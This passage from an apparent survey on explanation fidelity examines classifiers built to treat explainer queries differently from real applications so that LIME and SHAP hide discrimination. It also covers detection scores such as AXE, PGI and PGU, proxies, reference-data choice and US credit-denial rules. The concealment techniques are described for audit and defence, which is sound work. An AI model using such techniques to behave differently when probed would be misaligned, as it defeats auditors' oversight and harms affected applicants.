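An auditor can also use the normality scores for a simpler check of whether the model treats queries differently at all. Carmichael and Scheirer compare the distribution of scores for realistic cases with the distribution for the explainer's copies by subtracting the area under one cumulative curve from the area under the other. Each area, taken from 0 to 1, equals one minus the mean score, so the difference is essentially how much less normal the answers to queries look on average.

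| Data | Explainer | Plain model | Concealing, 1 harmless feature | Concealing, 2 harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 | – |
| | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 | – |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 flagged every concealing model and no plain ones, but for LIME only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. LIME's copies are less realistic than SHAP's, so even a plain model's outputs on them look somewhat abnormal.

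The LIME window is too narrow to rely on. The values for the plain COMPAS model and the concealing Communities and Crime models differ by only 0.01, and each has a standard deviation of 0.01 across trials. If the trials are independent and roughly normally distributed, the plain model would get the higher value in about one pair of trials in four. The windows also come from the same experiments they separate. An auditor with a new dataset would have no plain version of the model to calibrate against, and couldn't assume 0.115 is the right threshold. SHAP's wider window is more encouraging, though it rests on three plain models and five concealing ones.

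The test doesn't need much data. On COMPAS, the detector hardly got worse when the auditor had only a tenth of the cases, and the results became steady once she used more than about 1,000 altered copies, a small share of the millions that a full set of explanations requires. Detection also worked where the defence failed, on the concealing model that kept its protected feature out of first place. That model scored 0.12, so an auditor using a threshold inside the window would know not to trust the explanation, even without learning which feature it hid.

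### More realistic queries

An auditor can also try to make the queries look like ordinary cases, instead of discarding abnormal answers. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* replaced the usual perturbed samples in LIME and SHAP with samples from generators that preserve the relationships between features. For example, the original SHAP may give a large house the price of a small one, while a good generator gives most large houses high prices.

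The study counted how often the protected feature ranked first. A generator based on decision trees made LIME considerably more resistant on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. According to the study, this is likely because many features in Communities and Crime are shares of one population and must add up to 1, a constraint the generators probably miss. SHAP also did best with the tree-based generator, though it was less resistant than LIME. IME, another method based on Shapley values, was fairly resistant even with its ordinary perturbations.

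On models that concealed nothing, the improved sampling changed LIME's explanations considerably, while those of SHAP and IME stayed almost the same. So if an auditor's LIME ranking changes after she switches to a generator, the change doesn't prove concealment.

### Scores that rely on the same queries

A model that hides the features it uses can distort both the explainer's output and any fidelity score that needs no reference ranking. Rawal and colleagues tested this on the same three datasets. They wrote some explanations that ranked the protected feature first and others that ranked a harmless feature first, then checked which kind scored better on PGI and PGU, the two scores computed by adding noise to features.

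PGI rated a false explanation better in 3 of 10 tests, and PGU failed to rate the true one better in 7 of 10, a combined error rate of 50%. In one German Credit test, PGI was 0.032 for the true explanation and 0.148 for the false one, because the noise had made the borrower's file look like a query and the model responded as it does to queries. Ten tests per score are too few to tell whether PGI is better than PGU here, but they are enough to show that an auditor can't rely on either. AXE, the paper's own score, got all ten tests right because it uses only real cases.

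### Which inputs count

Calling any of these explanations unfaithful is open to a serious objection. LIME might send the lender's concealing model 5,000 altered copies of one application, and the model might decide nearly all of them by income. A formula that gives income the largest weight then describes those decisions correctly. On this view, the explainer worked correctly, and the auditor was wrong to assume that a ranking based on altered copies would also hold for real applicants.

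A model that hides the features it uses follows one rule on real cases and another on unrealistic inputs, so Chen and colleagues' advice to be "true to the model" doesn't determine which rule an explanation should reflect. Carmichael and Scheirer's score uses the rule for real cases as the reference, so a feature counts as used only if it is used in decisions on those cases. Rawal and colleagues defend the same choice more explicitly. They accept that the model uses other features on unrealistic inputs, and that an explanation of its behaviour there should name them, but they hold that an explanation of a real person's case should name the feature that decided it.

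The reply is convincing for an audit, because applicants are affected only by how the classifier treats real applications. An explanation that names income when gender decided the case also fails the American rule on credit refusals, however accurately it describes thousands of invented applications. But the objection correctly identifies where the error arises. LIME's regression can work perfectly and still produce an unfaithful explanation, because someone has read a result about invented inputs as a result about real ones.

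The reply also requires the reference ranking to match the model's behaviour, which it did not fully do in the experiments. The concealing model aimed at SHAP on German Credit agreed with the gender rule on only 83% of ordinary cases. If the gender rule and the harmless rule agree on about half of all borrowers, then the harmless rule must have decided about a third of the real cases to produce 17% disagreement. For those borrowers, an explanation that names the loan rate is correct, yet the score penalises it for not naming gender. A reference ranking based on the rule that decided each case would avoid this. For the models aimed at LIME, the same calculation shows that the harmless rule decided at most 2% of real cases, so the problem hardly matters there.

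Someone also has to decide which inputs are realistic. An 80-year-old first-time borrower is unusual but possible, and a concealing model may treat her application as a query from the explanation method. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, agree that behaviour outside the data may be irrelevant in practice, but warn that existing methods which stay within the data depend too heavily on its distribution and can also mislead. They keep the interventional approach but restrict it to inputs within the model's domain of validity. This should remove much of a concealing model's influence on the explanation, if the auditor can identify that domain at least as accurately as the model's owner can.

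### Limits of the experiments

Every classifier in these experiments decided ordinary cases by a single protected feature. A real lender might give gender a small weight among twenty other features, or use it only for borderline applicants. Concealment would then change fewer answers, leaving a weaker signal for both the detector and the rank correlation. The used/unused reference would also count gender and income equally, so an explanation that hid gender but ranked the other used features correctly could still score well.

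The models also consistently hid the features they used. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model owner who hides them only occasionally, and they cite earlier work that found occasional manipulation hard to detect. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* varied how cautious the concealing model was on COMPAS. Explanations ranked race first less often in some conditions, but still often enough to warn a regulator, especially with SHAP and IME. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of caution and one dataset. A few explanations that reveal the hidden feature can be enough to alert an auditor who checks each one, but averaging over all cases might obscure them.

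An audit outside the laboratory would also be harder in practice. Realistic cases can be expensive to collect, a company may charge for each query, and sending thousands of queries quickly may reveal the audit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that misleading explanations remain possible even when a model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations made after the fact and doesn't inspect the model itself.

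Computing the rank correlation also requires knowing which feature determines the model's decisions on real cases. Carmichael and Scheirer knew this because they wrote the rules. An auditor can run the neighbour-based detector and the defence on a model she knows nothing about, but she can't calculate the fidelity score she would need to check whether they worked.

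## What an auditor can tell without knowing the used features

An auditor who knew which features a lender's model uses could score an explanation against them, but she would hardly need the explanation. In practice, she has to judge fidelity from what she can compute: how closely LIME's formula fits the model's outputs, whether a ranking stays the same for similar applicants, how the output changes when the inputs are perturbed, and how well the top features predict real decisions. Each supports a conclusion about fidelity only with extra assumptions, and a model built to conceal the features it uses can make most of those assumptions false.

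### High surrogate fidelity

LIME reports how well its formula fits the model's outputs on the altered copies, usually as $R^2$, the share of the variation in those outputs that the formula reproduces. A high $R^2$ supports the ranking only if the model treats the copies as it treats real cases. Suppose the lender's concealing model decides real applications by gender but classifies every altered copy by whether income is high or low. A formula containing only income would then have an $R^2$ of 1.

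A low $R^2$ is also poor evidence against a ranking. Suppose a lender refuses applicants only when they have all of five particular problems, and each problem is present in half of the copies, independently of the others. The best linear formula correctly gives the five problems equal weight and every other feature none, but if all copies count equally, its $R^2$ is only 5/31, or about 0.16.

Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, tested whether $R^2$ separates correct explanations from incorrect ones. They used a neural network that detects singing in short excerpts of music. They divided each excerpt's spectrogram, a picture of the sound by time and frequency, into 20 segments that served as LIME's features. Then they reversed the network's decision with changes meant to be imperceptible to a listener. In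 some excerpts, changing a single segment was enough, so they knew which segment had caused the reversal.

LIME ranked that segment first in fewer than half of these excerpts. On average, the $R^2$ was only slightly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, and the two ranges overlapped strongly. When the group drew conspicuous shapes on the spectrograms, LIME found them, with fairly high $R^2$ values. Someone who had tested only the conspicuous shapes would have trusted both LIME and its $R^2$.

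Some of the "wrong" explanations may have correctly identified the segments that supplied most of the evidence for a decision, rather than the one that reversed it. LIME replaces a whole segment with average sound, which removes the original music along with the alteration. An altered segment can tip a decision even when other segments supply most of the evidence, and LIME could then reasonably rank those segments first. Even so, an auditor who wants to know what reversed the decision can't tell from $R^2$ whether LIME has found it.

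### A stable ranking

In 2019 Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could transform its explanation without changing the classifier's decision. They used rank correlation and top-k overlap to measure how much the explanation changed, and both became standard measures of stability. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses top-k overlap to compare explanations from different models that perform about equally well, with $k$ set at 5% to 25% of the features.

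Near-ties between features can lower both measures even when the scores have hardly changed, as also happens in comparisons between explainers. If income, savings and debts score 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 for one applicant and 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 for a nearly identical one, their order reverses and the top-feature overlap drops from 1 to 0.

The gap between two attributions matters because their order flips when the gap changes sign. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, train models to have wider gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest. They also show that numerical distance can mislead in the other direction. In their example, an altered explanation that was numerically closer to the original shared only two of the original's top three features, while a more distant one shared all three.

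Images pose a further problem because neighbouring pixels are often interchangeable. If a highlighted edge one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, a viewer sees the same explanation, but the top-k overlap is zero. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual measures penalise such shifts too heavily and proposes measures that account for pixel location. A table of loan applicants has no equivalent of neighbouring pixels, so an auditor would have to decide which attributions are close enough to count as tied.

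An auditor also needs to check that a metric's formula matches its description. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's rank correlation as the share of feature pairs that have the same order in both explanations, but its formula counts a pair only if the feature that comes earlier in the feature list ranks higher in both explanations. Two identical explanations can therefore score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the order of the list.

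Even a perfect measure of stability would give the auditor only weak evidence of fidelity. Instability counts against an explainer only if the model works the same way on the inputs she compares. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual measures largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, and they redefine which inputs count as similar. Stability can also come from the model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives limits on how much explanations can change when the input changes slightly, and these limits depend on how smoothly the model's output changes. If a concealing model answers every query based on income, its explanations are perfectly stable because they put income first for every applicant.

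The same paper has a more useful result for audits. If an explainer keeps inputs realistic when it removes features, its explanations change less between two models that differ only on unrealistic inputs, such as one that conceals its discrimination and one that discriminates openly.

### A ranking that changes with the decision

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose nearly the opposite test. They take a text and a slightly altered version that the classifier puts in a different class. Since the decision has changed, they argue, the reasoning must have changed too, and a faithful explanation should show it. They measure the difference between the two rankings by

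$$d = \frac{1-\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is a version of Kendall's tau that can handle texts of unequal length. Identical rankings get 0 and reversed ones get 1. Manna and Sett call a high value necessary for fidelity but not sufficient, and they mean the test mainly for rejecting bad explainers.

They tested six explainers on two language models with three kinds of small change. These are the average distances for BERT when the changes were to individual words, with comprehensiveness for comparison:

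| Explainer | Film reviews | News topics | Hate speech | Comprehensiveness, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Slope of the output | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Slope times input | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

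An explainer that ranked words at random would average about 0.5, much better than the slope and about the same as plain Integrated Gradients. Manna and Sett conclude that these two methods are not sensitive enough, but a test for rejecting bad explainers should reject the random one first.

The high values may arise simply because, with two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other. Suppose a linear classifier changes its decision from positive to negative, and the explainer gives signed attributions for whichever class the classifier chose. Every sign then flips and the ranking reverses, so the distance is close to 1 even though the classifier's formula is the same. An explainer that reports only the sizes of the attributions would get a distance near 0. This explanation would fit the lower values for LIME and SHAP on news, which has more than two classes.

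The lender's classifier also shows that a correct explanation can fail the test. If an auditor changes the applicant's gender from female to male, the decision flips from refusal to acceptance, but the correct explanation puts gender first both times. That explanation fails the test when features are ranked by absolute value, because the classifier applied the same rule to a different value of the same feature.

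### A good perturbation score

PGI and PGU failed many of the tests on concealing models. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain why such scores can't serve as independent checks. Many scores measure how well the attributions predict the model's output on altered versions of the input. For any score of this kind, one can define an explainer that chooses the attributions with the smallest prediction error on those altered inputs, so no explainer can do better on that score. With squared error and random noise around the input, this explainer is essentially LIME. As the noise shrinks, its attributions become the slope of the model's output at the input, and with a suitable choice of altered inputs they become SHAP values.

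A good score of this kind therefore shows mainly that the explainer and the evaluator tested the model in similar ways. For example, *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) presents SHAPE, an explanation for image classifiers designed to do well on tests that remove parts of the image. SHAPE beat the popular methods GradCAM and GradCAM++ on these tests, yet the paper itself describes it as an adversarial explanation that fools the tests.

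### AXE

Rawal and colleagues avoid invented inputs altogether. Their score, AXE, checks whether the top-ranked features are enough to recover the model's decisions on real cases. The auditor chooses a number of features $n$ and a number of neighbours $k$, and then does the following for each case $x_i$:

1. She takes the $n$ features with the largest absolute attributions in the explanation of $x_i$.
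2. She ignores all other features and finds the $k$ cases in the data that are closest to $x_i$.
3. She predicts the model's decision on $x_i$ from its decisions on those neighbours, and calls the prediction $\hat y_i$.

With $v$ cases and a model $m$, the score is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{AXE} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{i=1}^{v} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_i = m(x_i)\bigr].$$

Each neighbour's vote is the model's decision for it, not its true outcome in the data. Averaging the score over all values of $n$ avoids having to choose one.

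In an illustration with two features, the data form four clusters around the points (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model classifies points only by whether the first feature is positive. Neighbours that are close on the first feature all get the same decision, so an explanation that ranks it first scores about 1. An explanation that ranks the second feature first scores about 0.5, because neighbours that are close on that feature come from both sides of the boundary. PGI is zero for both explanations until the noise is large enough to move a point across the boundary, and by then many of the altered points no longer resemble the data.

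The table below gives the full results of the tests on concealing models, including the results for AXE. Besides the explanations that ranked the protected feature or a harmless one first, Rawal and colleagues wrote a third kind that ranked some other feature first. Each cell lists the values for protected, harmless and other features in that order, with a comma between the two harmless values if a model has two harmless features. Higher values are better for AXE and PGI, and lower values are better for PGU.

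| Data | Explainer deceived | AXE | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | LIME | 1.000 / 0.680 / 0.617 | 0.032 / 0.148 / 0.018 | 0.486 / 0.536 / 0.483 |
| | SHAP | 0.990 / 0.690 / 0.622 | 0.037 / 0 / 0.037 | 0.475 / 0.529 / 0.478 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.992 / 0.739 / 0.534 | 0.006 / 0 / 0.067 | 0.481 / 0.479 / 0.431 |
| | SHAP | 0.968 / 0.761 / 0.527 | 0.006 / 0.035 / 0.009 | 0.091 / 0.077 / 0.090 |
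| | LIME | 0.990 / 0.739, 0.735 / 0.533 | 0.006 / 0, 0.001 / 0.075 | 0.520 / 0.520, 0.524 / 0.464 |
| | SHAP | 0.956 / 0.746, 0.731 / 0.531 | 0.005 / 0.039, 0.041 / 0.010 | 0.104 / 0.090, 0.092 / 0.106 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 1.000 / 0.765 / 0.793 | 0.103 / 0 / 0.029 | 0.479 / 0.460 / 0.481 |
| | SHAP | 0.985 / 0.765 / 0.790 | 0.089 / 0.006 / 0.005 | 0.446 / 0.429 / 0.448 |
| | LIME | 0.995 / 0.760, 0.760 / 0.792 | 0.101 / 0.001, 0.001 / 0.034 | 0.534 / 0.536, 0.536 / 0.535 |
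| | SHAP | 0.955 / 0.760, 0.755 / 0.781 | 0.094 / 0.006, 0.005 / 0.008 | 0.479 / 0.470, 0.479 / 0.479 |

Rawal and colleagues (2026) report that AXE detects this kind of deception with a 100% success rate. They counted a test as a success if the explanation naming the protected feature scored better than those naming a harmless one. This comparison leaves out explanations that name some other feature. When those are included, PGI puts the true explanation clearly first only on Communities and Crime, so it fails six tests instead of three, and PGU fails eight instead of seven. AXE still passes all ten. PGI fails on COMPAS probably because the noise is too small to flip a yes-or-no feature such as race.

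However, AXE's perfect record was close to guaranteed. One feature determines these models' decisions in nearly every real case, so that feature alone is enough to predict nearly all of them, and no other feature can do better. The tests usefully show that concealment on invented inputs doesn't affect AXE, but they don't cover models that combine several features.

"Detection" also overstates the result, because the researchers knew which explanation was true and checked that it scored higher. An auditor who has only the false explanation sees a score of about 0.74 on COMPAS and has no obvious way to tell that this is low. The harmless features there were random columns, which should predict no better than the other features. They scored about 0.2 higher, and the paper gives no reason. An auditor could compare all the features by running AXE with $n=1$ on each one. On these models that would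 reveal the protected feature, but the test wouldn't use an explanation.

The algorithm as written searches the whole dataset for neighbours, so a case can be its own nearest neighbour and vote on its own decision. With five neighbours, evenly split decisions and no ties, a useless feature would score 11/16, or 0.69, instead of 0.5. An easy fix is to exclude each case from its own neighbours.

### Proxies and combinations

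AXE gives high scores to explanations whose features predict the model's decisions, even if the decisions don't depend on those features. The lender that removed gender from its rule refuses everyone with under three years in their job. If, as before, 95 of every 100 applicants are either women with short tenure or men with long tenure, an explanation that names tenure scores 1.00 and one that names gender scores about 0.95. AXE ranks the two explanations correctly, but an auditor who saw only the 0.95 would probably believe that the lender decides by gender.

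AXE can also rank explanations in the wrong order when a model combines features. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants who have at least two of three problems, and each problem is independently present in half of the applicants. Any one problem predicts the decision 75% of the time. If gender matches the decision 90% of the time, AXE with $n=1$ gives a higher score to an explanation that lists gender, which the model does not use, than to one that lists a problem the model does use. With $n=3$, the explanation that lists all three problems gets a perfect score.

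Exclusive or is harder still. If the output is A xor B and the four combinations are equally common, the cases that share a value of A are evenly split between the two outputs. AXE with $n=1$ then gives 0.5 to A, B and any irrelevant feature. With $n=2$ it gives 1 to A and B together and 0.5 to A with an irrelevant feature. Averaging over all $n$ for ten yes-or-no features, with plenty of data, gives 0.95 to an explanation that ranks A and B at the top and 0.55 to one that ranks A first and B last. The average separates the two explanations because it includes values of $n$ at which both features are present.

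AXE can also undervalue a correct explanation of a single case. Suppose the classifier that judges applicants under 25 by their savings and everyone else by their late payments is used where one applicant in ten is under 25, savings and late payments are unrelated, and each would lead to refusal half the time. For a 24-year-old, the correct explanation names savings. But most applicants with similar savings are older, so the classifier judged them by their late payments. With five neighbours, AXE recovers the decision 59% of the time from the correct explanation and 50% of the time from one that wrongly names late payments. The score is much higher if the explanation also includes age.

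An auditor with real files can sometimes tell a used feature from a proxy by checking cases where the two would lead to different decisions. In the tenure example, five files in every hundred belong to women with long tenure or men with short tenure. If the lender accepts those women and refuses those men, it decides by tenure. If it does the reverse, it decides by gender. A thousand files contain about fifty such cases, which is plenty to identify so simple a rule. With twenty correlated features, there may be no files that show which ones the lender uses.

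### Opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think the search for a better check is misguided when the people involved want different things. A developer looking for bugs wants an accurate explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue would rather have one that nobody can challenge. They start from European law, both in force and in draft in early 2022, under which explanations should build justified trust, help people contest decisions, and show them how to do better next time. Explanations can serve these purposes only if they are true.

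They then argue that a complicated model generally has no single true explanation. LIME, SHAP and searches for the smallest change that would alter a decision each describe something real about the model, and nothing in the model determines which description to use. This is right about close cases, as the disputes over averaging and relevance show, but it doesn't make every explanation acceptable. If no real applicant's decision depends on income, an explanation that ranks income first is wrong under any definition of use based on how the model treats real applicants.

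A provider can influence the explanations without lying, because it chooses the explainer, the settings, the reference data, and the exact model among many that are about equally accurate. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person on whom they agreed. Both explanations may have been faithful, since the two models may well use different features. A provider could therefore deploy whichever model gives the explanations it prefers.

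An easier way to hide a used feature is to choose the reference data. Suppose a lender's risk score adds 0.5 for women and 0.3 for applicants with low income, 40% of applicants are women, and half of each sex have low income. For a woman with low income, interventional SHAP gives $0.5 \times (1-0.4) = 0.30$ to gender and $0.3 \times (1-0.5) = 0.15$ to income. If the lender uses only women as reference data, gender gets $0.5 \times (1-1) = 0$ and income still gets 0.15. These values are calculated correctly, and the lender could say that it was comparing her with similar people.

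A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the explainer, its settings and the reference data before anyone computes an explanation. Bordt and colleagues would object that the regulator has no principled basis for choosing them. That may be true, but a somewhat arbitrary standard is still better than letting the lender choose. The stronger objection is that the lender would still control the model, and could train one whose prescribed explanations look harmless, as those of the concealing models do.

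In the last step of their argument, an examiner must be able to query the model to check the explanations. With that access, she can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing acceptance rates between groups on data she chooses, so she no longer needs the lender's explanations. This holds even if the lender discloses its code and training data.

The argument is persuasive for a lender that refuses all women and accepts all men, because a hundred real decisions would expose it faster than any explainer could. But an examiner facing a hundred features may not know which ones to test, and an attribution can suggest where to look even if it can't serve as proof. Bordt and colleagues grant that the examiner's own tests might resemble explanation methods, and insist only that she design and run them. So they object mainly to explanations that the lender produces. An auditor who runs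 LIME herself doesn't have to rely on the lender's chosen settings, but the model may still detect her queries.

A refused applicant is in a worse position than either. She can't query the model and receives only one explanation of one decision, so the lender's explanation isn't redundant for her.

### Credit-denial notices

The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B sets out how they must do so. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must include every factor that was a principal reason, but they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

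The duty to give accurate reasons has survived recent changes in policy, as has the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much else. In 2026 it removed Regulation B's "effects test", which could make a practice unlawful because of its effects on a protected group even if the lender did not intend them.

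This makes the difference between a used feature and a proxy more important. A lender that refuses short-tenured applicants and one that refuses women may make nearly identical decisions. Under Regulation B, refusing women is plainly unlawful, but refusing short-tenured applicants may now be lawful unless the lender chose tenure as a stand-in for gender. A score like AXE, which is nearly perfect for either explanation of either lender, can't settle such a case by itself.

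The official text also gives lenders some freedom in choosing reasons, and it offers two sample methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for income and 12 for savings, applicants at or slightly above the passing score average 25 and 20, and all applicants average 18 and 22. Her largest shortfall is income under the first method and savings under the second. Either reason would be acceptable, so an auditor can't call a notice false just because another permitted method gives a different answer.

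Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for writing these notices that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

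Two choices in the method affect what the applicant learns. The first is which approved profile she is compared with. The bank's researchers illustrate the method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature, although their procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why she was refused rather than accepted. If she is compared with a very strong profile, the notice might give her savings as a reason even if applicants who barely passed had saved no more than she had.

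The second question is how to treat factors that act together. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor in the pair 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

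The perturbation scores don't resolve this, because they rank the notices differently. Removing the two named factors lowers the risk score by 5.5, while removing credit use and missed payments lowers it by 7, so a notice naming those two scores higher on comprehensiveness. The bank's notice scores higher on sufficiency, because its two factors alone keep 5.5 of the added risk and the alternative's keep only 3. Prioritizing the largest single correction doesn't work in general either. When either of two problems is enough for a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so this method yields no reason.

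Shanklin and colleagues' analysis partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because the legal setting rules out some of the choices a lender could otherwise exploit. The analysis makes the claim in a notice more definite, but it doesn't give the applicant a way to check that claim. An auditor with access to the lender's files could check it without altering any applications. If a notice lists income and debts, she can look for accepted applicants with no more income and no less debt than the rejected applicant. One or two might have had some offsetting strength, but if there are hundreds, and nearly all are men, the notice has probably left out a principal reason.
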